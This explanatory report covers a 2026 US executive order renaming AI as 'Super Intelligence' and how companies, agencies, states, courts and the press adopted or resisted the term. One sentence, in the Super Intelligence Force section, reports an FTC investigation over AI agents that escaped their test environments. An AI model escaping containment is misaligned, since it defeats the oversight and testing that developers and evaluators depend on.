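| October 9 | Salesforce | "AIforce" became "SIforce" | Product name |
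| By October 11 | Microsoft | A blog post by Satya Nadella, and later a shareholder letter | Executive's words |
| October 21 | Tesla | Elon Musk's remarks on an earnings call, where he used both terms | Executive's words |
| October 21 | Meta | Possibly nothing, since Mark Zuckerberg already spoke of "personal superintelligence" | Executive's words |

The executives who appeared with Trump at the White House on September 29 were still getting used to the term. Some kept saying "AI", Lawler reports, while Musk caught himself and switched to "SI". Huang used the new name repeatedly in a panel discussion. He slipped once, corrected himself and said, "I am going to get good at this."

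### From SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI

On Sunday, October 4, Musk posted on X that there would be no more AI and that SI was better. A user asked him whether SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit behind the Grok chatbot and X, could become SpaceXSI. "Yes, we will make that change," Musk replied, without giving a date. It would be the unit's third name of the year (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). SpaceX had bought xAI in February and introduced the name SpaceXAI, with a new logo, only on July 6. Musk was therefore giving up a three-month-old brand, a much smaller loss than giving up an established one.

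On October 10, Musk posted a screenshot of the unit's X account, now called "SpaceX Super Intelligence" with the handle @SpaceXSI, according to *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026), a short item in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. By the time SpaceX published its third-quarter results on October 20, it had renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence", according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The same month, SpaceX introduced the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network for consultants who install Grok at other companies and software firms that connect their products to it. More than 130 partners had early access, according to *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program* (Kovar, 2026).

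SpaceXAI has therefore become SpaceXSI in the names that customers and investors see. A company can rename an account or a sales program whenever it likes, but it has to file documents with a state to change its legal name. Neither Gerut nor Kovar mentions such a filing.

The segment's new name matters most, because it appears in SpaceX's formal financial reports. SpaceX's filing identified Super Intelligence as the new name of its former Artificial Intelligence segment, a part of the business whose results it reports separately, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment had quarterly revenue of $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier and more than half of the company's total. The quarter ended on September 30, before Musk announced any change of name.

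SpaceX's "Super Intelligence" segment, like the federal definition, covers much more than very capable systems. Advertising brought in $538 million, about 7% of the segment's revenue. The rest came from what SpaceX calls solutions and infrastructure, which includes renting out computing capacity. Gerut lists Anthropic and Google, neither of which took up the new name, among the customers for that capacity.

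### Bezos, Benioff and Nadella

Jeff Bezos, who no longer runs Amazon but is chief executive of the AI company Project Prometheus, told Fox News, "I do like SI." He said "artificial" is unflattering because nobody wants an artificial sweetener or artificial flavoring. *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) doesn't date the remark but links to a copy of it on the social network Bluesky. The post's web address, which encodes the time of posting, shows that it went up in the early evening of October 7, Washington time.

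Bezos seems to have spoken before Trump raised the pressure on October 8. That day, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the White House considered anyone who used "artificial intelligence" instead of the new term to be the enemy. *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (문, 2026), a Korean account of the companies' changes of wording, includes the post.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, afterward renamed a product that the company had only recently announced. "AIForce is officially SIForce," he wrote on X. *SIgh* (Siegler, 2026) links to Benioff's post with the new logo. The post's address gives its time as 4:39 p.m. in Washington on October 9. The Salesforce web page for the renamed product still had "artificial-intelligence" in its address. The product has no connection to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a federal body with a similar name.

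By October 11, Satya Nadella of Microsoft had published a blog post with "Super Intelligence" in the title. Siegler counts four uses of the term in about 500 words, and none of "AI". Nadella argued that someone other than frontier model developers should provide protection for AI, a job Siegler thinks Microsoft would be glad to take on. The name was an odd fit for a post about the dangers of models, since Kratsios expected it to calm people. Readers who knew the older meaning of superintelligence could easily have thought Nadella was warning about that.

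### Huang's defense of the term

According to Hendrix, Huang defended the new name and Trump's reasons for it in an interview with Bloomberg on October 14. Huang was then chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, a post he left in mid-November. Lawler had already described him on October 1 as apparently "leading the charge".

Huang's support carried more weight than that of most executives because so many companies developing AI buy Nvidia's chips. But it consisted of what he said and wrote, and neither Hendrix nor Siegler mentions any Nvidia product or division with a new name. Siegler remembers Huang talking about "AI" all the time for years, and suggests that Huang may never use the term in public again, or at least not until Trump's presidency ends.

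### The third-quarter earnings calls

CNBC reported on October 30 that Trump's allies in technology had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on their companies' quarterly earnings calls with analysts. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* (2026) names Zuckerberg and Musk as the executives who did so.

The swap was incomplete. 문 reports that on Tesla's October 21 call, Musk said in a discussion of humanoid robots that the company was not yet really using any advanced "AI or SI". He may have meant the two terms as synonyms, or SI as something more advanced. Either way, he was still saying "AI" 17 days after announcing an end to its use.

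Zuckerberg said on Meta's call the same day that he aimed to deliver personal SI to everybody, in 문's Korean rendering. This is weak evidence that he adopted Trump's term. He had opened an earlier earnings call by saying that Meta was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people" (South, *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*, June 2026), and he was still promoting the same idea in August (Mion, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, 2026). The two terms sound identical when spoken. Showing that Zuckerberg had changed his usage would require examples of him saying "SI" for short or calling Meta's existing software super intelligence.

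Accounts of Microsoft's usage conflict. On October 22, Yahoo Finance posted on X that Microsoft, Meta and IBM had "all ditched AI for SI" in that week's earnings releases, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) repeated the claim. 문 found that Microsoft had kept "AI" in its results and used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders under Nadella's name. 문's version is more convincing because it distinguishes the two documents and gives a count for one of them. Yahoo Finance may have treated the letter as part of the results. Among these accounts, only Yahoo Finance and 24/7 Wall St. report that IBM made the change.

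Without a matching count of "AI" in the letter, the count of eight doesn't show whether Nadella replaced the old name or used both. The blog post is better evidence of replacement, because Siegler checked it for both terms.

### The companies that kept "AI"

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept using "AI" in their third-quarter results, according to 문, who reports no explanation from either company. Amazon did so even though its founder, Bezos, likes "SI".

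Sam Altman of OpenAI had not used the new term in public by October 12, as far as Pearl could find, and he had posted "AI" on X as recently as October 6. Pearl points out that OpenAI could not fully adopt the term without changing its own name. OpenAI also had a practical reason to avoid the term, because it had used "superintelligence" since 2023 for future systems far beyond today's. If it used nearly the same word for ChatGPT, readers of its safety documents could no longer be sure which systems it meant. Altman has not publicly given this reason.

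The position of Anthropic's Dario Amodei is less clear. He signed the White House accord, but Pearl found that he had been quiet since an interview published just before the September 29 meeting, and gave him a question mark. His two weeks of silence do not show that he refused to use the new name.

Signing the accord was a poor predictor of who would use the name. Pearl writes that, according to Trump, the signers had acknowledged that they would adopt it. Of the six, only Musk and Huang had clearly done so by the end of October, and Zuckerberg's case is doubtful. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, whose parent kept "AI" in its results, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Bezos, Benioff and Nadella adopted the term without signing the accord.

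AI companies would not discuss the matter on the record with Lawler. Speaking anonymously, some representatives said their companies generally supported the change and planned to say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government. Others did not expect the term to catch on outside those settings. A company that kept "AI" on its website may therefore have used "SI" in Washington, so word counts of public documents probably understate how often companies used the new name.

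One of Lawler's sources compared the situation to Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America. Many oil executives, though not all, adopted that name both in public and inside their companies. Like AI companies, oil companies depend on federal decisions, such as those on offshore drilling leases, but they could adopt the new name without renaming what they sell.

### What the order and the website can explain

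SI.gov played no visible part in companies' adoption of the name. The site went online on October 12 or 13. By then, Musk had announced SpaceXSI and shown the renamed account, Benioff had renamed a product, Nadella had published his post and Bezos had praised the term on television. Huang gave his interview a day or two after the site opened, but he had been using the name for at least two weeks. The companies were also ahead of the White House's web staff. AI.gov did not contain the new name on October 2, two days before Musk promised to make the change.

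The order's effect is harder to separate from that of Trump's other actions. He announced the name on September 22, signed the order and met the executives on September 29, and called users of the old name the enemy on October 8. Most of the companies that adopted the name did so during those 17 days or just after. The order alone cannot have obliged any company to act.

The timing supports crediting Trump's campaign as a whole with most of the changes. Musk chose a name containing "AI" in July and dropped it in October, and nothing about the unit's products explains why. Benioff renamed his product the day after Trump's threat, though he could have been planning it already, since a new logo takes some time to design. Neither the order nor the website prompted Meta's use of "superintelligence", because Zuckerberg chose the word in 2025, when Trump was still only complaining about "artificial".

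### Why companies adopted the name

Siegler argues that the name became a test of loyalty to Trump. He thinks executives have little choice, because a president who feels slighted can hurt their companies and shareholders. He cites Apple's Tim Cook, who had cultivated Trump for years. After Cook skipped one foreign trip that Trump wanted him to join, Trump said publicly that he had "a little problem" with him, and Cook later gave Trump a golden gift in the Oval Office. Although this example is about a trip rather than a name, it does show that Trump notices small refusals.

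Trump's October 8 threat supports this explanation, as does the plan by anonymous representatives to say "SI" in front of him. But it does not easily explain why Amazon and Alphabet kept the old name, since they have as much to lose from a hostile White House as Salesforce does. Writing three weeks after the threat, 문 reports no punishment of either company. Siegler also notes that Musk praised the new name shortly before Trump gave him a national medal, but the timing proves little because the government normally chooses recipients well before the ceremony.

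A desire for federal contracts is a related but more ordinary motive. Using an agency's vocabulary helps a supplier sell to it, whatever the supplier's executives think of the president. Lawler's sources directly support this motive for companies' dealings with the government, but it explains much less about the public changes, since agencies don't buy products through earnings calls or Fox News interviews. Calling a product SIforce also gives Salesforce no legal advantage in competing for federal contracts, because the renaming order defines Super Intelligence by the existing statutory definition of AI. None of these accounts connects a particular contract with a company's change of name.

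The marketing explanation has two versions, one about the public and one about investors. Lawler writes that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear a public backlash that could delay data centers, and he presents the new label as part of an effort to change the subject. Huang's phrase "super intelligence factories" fits this explanation, since Nvidia sells the chips that go into them. But only 9% of Americans preferred the new name in the YouGov poll, so a company looking for a name that consumers already liked would be unlikely to choose it.

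24/7 Wall St. favors the explanation about investors, calling the new vocabulary a way to justify the next round of capital spending. SpaceX does have a lot to justify, since its Super Intelligence segment accounted for $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter. But Amazon and Alphabet are also spending heavily on data centers, and they made their case to investors with the old name. 24/7 Wall St. also calls the change at Microsoft, Meta and IBM "coordinated", but its only evidence is the timing, and many large companies report their results in the same few weeks.

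Some executives may simply like the term. The evidence for this is strongest for Bezos, who gave a reason and seems to have done so before Trump's threat. But his reason is close to Trump's, and he gave it on a channel that Trump is known to watch. Musk called the new name better without explaining why. If he had long thought so, he could have used it when he renamed the unit in July, but he chose SpaceXAI.

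## How agencies, Congress and other governments have handled the term

Federal agencies had less choice about the new name than companies did. Giella reports that by early December 2026 officials had mostly complied with the September 29 executive order, but some of the largest departments still used both names, sometimes on the same web page.

### What agencies write

Within three days of the signing, NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, posted a notice that it was "working to update its communications to incorporate the term", according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. "Incorporate" is looser than the order's "in place of" and leaves room for documents that use both names.

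The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms during the transition. In a survey of the rollout published on November 2, *MIT Technology Review* found that most government websites had switched terms quietly and that some federal employees were spending their time writing guides to the new vocabulary, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026).

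The table lists examples from that survey and from Giella alongside a November event at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026) describes the event.

| Agency | Document or event | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Roundtable on financial data, November 9 | "In the age of super intelligence" |
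| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Request for companies to build surveillance for detention facilities | "SI-powered" |
| State Department | Web page on Pax Silica, a program to secure the AI supply chain | "Super Intelligence" near the top, "AI" four times further down |
| Department of Energy | Announcement of Genesis Mission research awards | "Super Intelligence for science", but "AI" in half of 12 listed projects |
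| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A press release | "Superintelligence", as one word |
| Department of Defense | Announcement of Project Meridian, September 30 | The old terms |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Recent press releases, as of early November | The old terms |

The SEC is the clearest case of full adoption in this group. *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that its chairman, Paul Atkins, used the new name when he said that SI offered an extraordinary opportunity to make markets more efficient but depended on the quality of its data.

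The immigration agency's request matters more in practice, because companies have to decide whether to answer it. A camera system trained to distinguish people from shadows would probably qualify as "SI-powered".

The State Department seems to have rewritten only the top of its Pax Silica page. The order exempts earlier documents, but that is a weak excuse for leaving the rest, since the department's October cable extended the change to websites. The Department of Energy has a better reason for keeping the old term. Its awards went to projects with names such as AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS), and changing "AI" to "SI" would break the acronym.

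The FTC made a small mistake by writing the term as one word, "superintelligence." That is also the older technical term for a hypothetical machine, so a reader could think a press release about existing products was about such a machine.

The Pentagon announced Project Meridian a day after Trump signed the order, though staff had presumably written the announcement earlier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still saying "AI" in an interview on October 3. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the new term had reached the Pentagon by mid-November, though some experts called it "more aspirational than accurate". The article's keywords still include the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central office for the technology. This is weak evidence of the office's current name, but it shows which name the publisher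 expected readers to look for.

The General Services Administration calls its AI service for federal employees USAi, a brand name that contains the old initials. No statute prescribes that name, so on its face the order would have the agency change it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on Truth Social on October 4, was the first federal body with the new name. Two weeks earlier he had called it the "AI Force". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge.

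| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence |
| Vice chairs | Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman; Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer |
| Other members | Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Outside advisers | Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; David Sacks, the previous AI czar |

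The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that the force's charter requires it to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing overregulation. Clayton said a report on the technology's risks and opportunities was due within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. The report is also supposed to cover how the government handles disclosure of security breaches. Recommendations are supposed to follow on how agencies can respond better with their existing powers.

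The force can draw only on those existing powers. It has no statutory authority and no budget, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It cannot fine a company, compel testimony or stop a model's release. Its members can do some of these things in their other jobs, so its influence depends on whether they act together. Stan describes its task as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

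Ferguson's two roles may conflict. The FTC under him had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. A company that expects a formal demand from Ferguson's investigators has reason to be guarded with a task force on which he is a vice chair. But a task force without the FTC would lack one of the few federal agencies already investigating such an escape.

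Clayton had rejected a coordinated slowdown before Trump appointed him. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he told CNBC, and he later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the risk of not being first was high. The force therefore began with a chairman who shared Trump's view of the race, though it has yet to report its conclusions about the dangers.

The group's name is not settled. Giella calls it the Super Intelligence Task Force and credits it with new guidance on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI. But the press release she links to concerns a Super Intelligence Task Force at the Justice Department, which may be a separate body with nearly the same name. In December 2025 Trump had told the department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and the department may have renamed that task force.

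### The definition due on November 28

No proposed definition of Super Intelligence was public by early December. Kratsios's 60-day deadline passed on November 28, and on December 6 Giella still gave the borrowed statutory definition as the federal one.

Kratsios may have met the deadline despite the silence. Accounts still differ on whether his draft went to Trump or to Congress. If it went only to Trump, the White House could have it without having made it public. Kratsios could also be late. Officials often miss the deadlines in executive orders, usually without consequence.

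Meanwhile the borrowed definition stays in force, which for now spares companies the diverging definitions that lawyers had warned about.

There is also no public sign of a bill that would write Trump's term into law. The best-known AI bill of the autumn kept the word "artificial," which Trump dislikes, though it also used "superintelligence," the word he chose. On September 23, the day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

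Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the target of the ban as "one type of AI", whereas the renaming order uses "Super Intelligence" for every type. If the bill adopted the order's usage, its ban would cover not only a hypothetical technology but all AI, including spam filters.

On December 1, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed on X that from 2027 Congress would not call the technology SI, except when referring to a frontier language model that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu cannot guarantee what other members will say, and some Republicans will probably use Trump's term in speeches. But existing statutes will keep "artificial intelligence" unless both chambers vote to change it, so opponents of the new name do not need to pass any legislation.

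### Mullin's correction on November 13

The most widely noticed use of the new name came when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin corrected a reporter on the White House lawn during the nationwide ground stop of flights.

Hendrix collected some of the reactions. One Bluesky user wrote that the whole aviation industry was at a standstill while Mullin worried about Trump "barking at him for not using his preferred computer pronoun". The technology writer Charlie Warzel posted, "Release me from this hell."

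The order didn't require Mullin to correct the reporter, since he could have complied by saying "SI" in his own reply. He then answered the question, although on the widest reading of the order's "will not acknowledge" clause he should have refused it. His answer is better evidence than the correction of how officials read the order. If even a cabinet secretary keen enough to correct a reporter during an emergency treats the clause this way, an agency is unlikely to reject a letter for containing "AI".

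### States and courts

California Governor Gavin Newsom responded to Trump's order with his own on September 30, a day after Trump signed. Under Newsom's order, state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence" regardless of any "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government uses. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) is subtitled "Signs executive order declaring the obvious" and quotes Newsom as saying that super intelligence "is clearly not coming from the White House".

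California's agencies could have kept the old name without Newsom's order. A later governor can also revoke the order, although Newsom's office used the word "permanently."

The laws Newsom signed with it will probably do more to preserve the term "artificial intelligence." One stops employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss a worker. Another requires them to disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. Others cover AI in health care and labels for AI-generated material. For national employers, these laws add to the split between state and federal vocabulary that Dickey predicted the same day.

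Republican states have existing laws of their own that use the term "artificial intelligence". Texas enacted the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, and its legislature would have to amend the act to change the title. Most state legislatures do not meet in the autumn, so the sessions that open in January 2027 will give the first real indication of whether any state wants to follow Trump.

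Judges are outside the executive branch and can choose their own terms. When a case depends on a statute, though, they have to work with its wording, which for now is "artificial intelligence". The Justice Department is part of the executive branch, and the order's list of official writing is broad enough to cover its lawyers' briefs. A government lawyer could argue about a company's "SI system" and receive an opinion about its "AI system". That should cause no trouble while the definitions match, though a careful lawyer would explain the term in a footnote. In 2025, before Trump changed the term, the federal judiciary's rule-makers proposed a rule of evidence for "machine-generated" material, a phrase that describes the evidence's origin and uses neither name.

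### Europe, the UN and standards bodies

The European Union's main statute on the subject, the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, uses the old name, and companies that sell in Europe have to work out whether their products are "AI systems" under it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the act to change the term, and neither has an obvious reason to do so.

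In May 2026 the EU also ratified a Council of Europe treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Stan contrasts this with Washington's order not to acknowledge the term "artificial intelligence". The contrast is a little unfair because the EU ratified the treaty four months before the order. The United States had signed the convention in 2024, under President Biden, though signing did not bind it to the terms. State Department officials who have to mention the convention still need the words "artificial intelligence" to identify it.

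At the UN, American diplomats can say "SI" in their own speeches, as the State Department told them to, but they cannot rewrite texts that other countries have agreed to. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, both with the old term in their names. In negotiations over a new resolution, the Americans could propose "Super Intelligence" and offer a concession in exchange. Other governments would have reason to hesitate even if they did not care about the name, because the distinction between "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" may be lost in translation.

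ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organizations, have a joint committee on the subject called "Artificial intelligence". In 2022 it published ISO/IEC 22989, a standard that defines the field's basic terms. National standards bodies vote on revisions. The American member is the American National Standards Institute, a private organization that the order does not bind. NIST employees who help draft standards are federal officials and must follow the order in their official writing, so an American delegation could include people with different instructions about which term to use.

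### The press, and Trump's claim about the SEC

News organizations have mostly kept "AI", including some that Trump might have expected to adopt the new term. On October 27 he criticized the *Wall Street Journal* for avoiding "the name which virtually everyone else is using, or soon will be", and suggested that a new rule would soon go further than his order. Newsmax was not using "super intelligence" either, according to the *MIT Technology Review* survey, although its anchor Ed Henry had thanked a White House adviser for correcting him on air in September.

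On November 28, the day the definition was due, Trump complained on Truth Social that the Fox News host Shannon Bream "says, 'Artificial,' over and over again" and announced that Atkins "will soon be making that term mandatory". Tangermann (2026), who openly considers the idea ridiculous, observes in *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name* that the name had not caught on even among Fox personalities. In a separate post, Trump wrote that Fox and the *Journal* "never use" the new name, but that this was fine because the name would win in the end.

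The SEC cannot tell Bream what to say. It regulates securities markets, while the Federal Communications Commission oversees broadcasters, and the First Amendment limits either agency's power over the words a journalist uses. Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Hill, describes two options for Atkins. He could require SEC staff to use the term, which the renaming order probably does already. Or the commission could propose a rule, which would involve public comment and could lead to a court challenge.

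Such a rule could apply at most to companies the SEC regulates, for instance by governing the wording of their annual reports. It would be in tension with the agency's own enforcement work, which in 2024 included penalizing two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". A company required to describe its invoice-sorting software as "Super Intelligence" might well mislead investors unless it defined the term alongside. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately answered The Hill's questions, and Trump may have been referring only to the language Atkins had used at the roundtable.

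Journalists use the new name when it is part of a title. Riley's headline about Trump launching the "Super Intelligence Force" uses the body's official name but keeps the ordinary term in calling Clayton "AI czar". Others put the new term in quotation marks. Both practices let reporters quote the government accurately without adopting its vocabulary.

The larger worry in the *MIT Technology Review* article is that the name could become a test of political loyalty. It cites the White House's treatment of the Associated Press (AP). In February 2025 the White House barred AP reporters from some events because the AP kept writing "Gulf of Mexico", though it also acknowledged Trump's new name. A federal judge ruled that April that officials could not exclude the AP for its choice of words, but in June an appeals court let them keep it out of small spaces such as the Oval Office while the case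 continued. Trump has called people who say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, but no similar exclusion over that term was publicly known by early December.

### Gulf of America, Department of War and Lake America

Trump's earlier renamings show how far a name can travel without a law behind it.

| New name | Where Trump could require it | Who else took it up | Who kept the old name |
|---|---|---|---|
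| Gulf of America (2025) | Federal maps and documents | Google Maps for users in the United States, Florida's legislature, many oil executives | Mexico, the Associated Press |
| Department of War (2025) | Letters, ceremonies and other non-statutory uses | AI companies in statements about their dealings with the department | Congress in its statutes, much of the press |
| Lake America (2026) | Federal maps and documents | Few people, by Inquisitr's account | Most of the public, which still says Lake Ontario |
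| Super Intelligence (2026) | New federal documents and websites | SpaceX and Salesforce in product or division names | California's government, most news organizations |

The Gulf's new name spread furthest, partly because place names have an official register. Google said it follows government sources when a country changes a name, so it changed the label for American users once federal officials had updated their database. Mexican users still saw "Gulf of Mexico", and people elsewhere saw both names. Names of technologies have no comparable register, so newspapers follow their readers' usage when deciding what to call AI.

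Florida's example is the most encouraging for Trump. Its legislature voted in 2025 to put "Gulf of America" into state law, which no president could have ordered it to do. A Republican state could do the same for Super Intelligence, but this would cause more legal trouble because changing a technical term in a statute, unlike changing a place name, invites argument about whether the law now covers different systems.

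The Department of War is a closer parallel, because there too Trump changed what officials say without changing the statute. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote "Department of War" in public statements about their dealings with it in 2026, much as some AI companies now plan to say "SI" in Washington. Journalists could avoid both names by writing "the Pentagon," but AI has no such neutral nickname.

Lake Ontario lies partly in Canada, where Trump's order renaming it has no legal effect. The lake also shares its old name with the Canadian province on its northern side.

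## The dispute over using "super intelligence" for all AI

"Super intelligence" had another meaning before the Trump administration used it for all AI. On September 23, the day after Trump's UN speech, Vinay Patel pointed out in Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) that the term described hypothetical machines that would exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Trump's renaming of Lake Ontario did not create this ambiguity, because no other lake was named "Lake America".

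Critics have also objected that the name makes ordinary software sound more capable than it is, that Trump offered it in place of a safety policy, and that a president should not choose the word. The name's defenders have answered each objection, but some of their answers are weak.

### Two meanings for one word

People who warn about superintelligence kept using the word in its older sense after the speech. On September 24, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gave the Future of Life Institute's response to world leaders' calls at the UN to "rein in" what the title calls the "superintelligence race". The institute means a race to build machines that outthink everybody. The headline on SI.gov, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", uses the federal definition, which also covers competition to sell better spam filters. Readers who compare the two could wrongly assume that Aguirre and the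 White House disagreed about the same race.

In *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026), the linguist Tony Thorne reports asking two chatbots about the choice between "AI" and "SI". ChatGPT favored "AI" because "SI" can make a prediction "sound like a description of an existing reality". Although a chatbot's preference counts for little, chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so ChatGPT's answer is fair evidence of what most writers meant by "super intelligence" before Trump adopted it. Gemini added that "SI" had already been used as short for "synthetic intelligence".

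Trump used "Super Intelligence" in two senses in the renaming order. In a passage Giella quotes, Trump wrote that improving systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", which treats it as something beyond AI. The order's definition, however, covers exactly what Congress calls AI.

### A ban on superintelligence, read both ways

The confusion matters most when people want to ban or require something. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public clearly supports building it.

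*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the first signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 71,000.

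A note above the call describes superintelligence as something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. An official applying the ban in this sense would look at what a project is meant to produce. The ban would cover a laboratory's attempt to build a system that surpasses people at nearly everything, but not a spam filter or a program that only reads X-rays, even if it reads them better than any radiologist. Large general models still in training are harder to classify, because their developers may not know how capable a model is until they have built it.

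If the word had its federal definition, the signers would be calling for a prohibition on developing any system that meets the statutory definition of AI, including the X-ray program and the spam filter. Companies could perhaps keep running their existing software, because the signers want to stop development, not use. But a spam filter has to keep learning from new junk mail, and a strict official could call each round of training "development". The signers would also contradict themselves, because their note begins by welcoming "innovative AI tools" for the health and prosperity they may bring.

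Using "superintelligence" for all AI could make the ban absurdly wide, and the condition for lifting it would stop making sense. Scientists agree that people can build spam filters safely, but they do not agree on this about machines far more intelligent than humans. If one word covers both, there is no single answer to whether scientists agree that "superintelligence" is safe to build. A careless reader might decide that most of it was plainly safe, consider the condition met, and lift the ban for the systems that the signers feared.

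The same thing happens with other kinds of document. The provisions in this table are invented.

| Provision | Coverage in the older sense | Coverage in the federal sense |
|---|---|---|
| A law: "No company may develop superintelligence" | A few laboratories with very ambitious projects | Any business that builds or trains AI software |
| A treaty: "Each party shall report superintelligence incidents within a day" | Probably nothing yet | Every serious fault in any AI system, from chatbots to mail filters |
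| A company's safety policy: "The board must approve the release of any superintelligence" | A release that may be years away | Each update to each AI product |
| A budget: "$1 billion to promote superintelligence" | An attempt to build what the Statement's signers want to ban | Ordinary AI research |

Arguments about policy can fail in the same way. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses whether the United States should restrict exports of advanced computer chips to China. Some analysts argue that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals would find it hard to imitate quickly, and the country should tighten its controls as far as it can enforce them. If progress is about to level off, the case for strict controls is weaker. If "superintelligence" means all AI, as it does in federal usage, it makes no sense to ask whether it is imminent,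 because AI such as spam filters has existed for decades.

Defenders can fairly reply that no competent lawyer would make these mistakes. A private institute published the Statement almost a year before the order, and its note gives the intended meaning. The order defines its own term and capitalizes it. Plenty of words have two meanings without causing trouble, such as "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money.

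The reply works for carefully drafted documents, but less well for speech, where listeners can't hear capital letters, and for headlines, which have no room for definitions. The two meanings of "bank" cause few problems because rivers and savings seldom come up in the same conversation, but a Senate hearing on AI may well cover both spam filters and superhuman machines. Even Giella, whose article explains the difference between the terms, writes at one point that agencies must replace AI with "SI or superintelligence".

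The order also left officials without an agreed name for the hypothetical machine. An American diplomat who receives a draft treaty on "superintelligence" has to explain to colleagues that it is not about SI. Officials could use "artificial superintelligence", the term in the Sanders and Casar bill, but this would be slightly awkward because the government is trying to stop using the word "artificial".

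### Whether the systems deserve the name

Eric Sammons, who edits the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, argues in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the old name is correct. AI can mimic human intelligence remarkably well, he says, so "artificial" and "intelligence" both describe it. He thinks "super" implies that the machine has real intelligence, and more of it than people have. Sammons considers this a dangerous misunderstanding because he believes AI is a different kind of thing from a human mind.

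Defenders can point to results that nobody would have expected from a system that only imitates people. In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021), the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner had a neural network propose mathematical objects such as graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, and scored each one by how close it came to disproving an open conjecture. The network learned from its best attempts, without human examples, and found counterexamples to several conjectures.

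Another result comes from research on AI itself. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a program that uses language models to write and improve computer code, had found a better way to split up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models than the one Google's experts had designed. The new method cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

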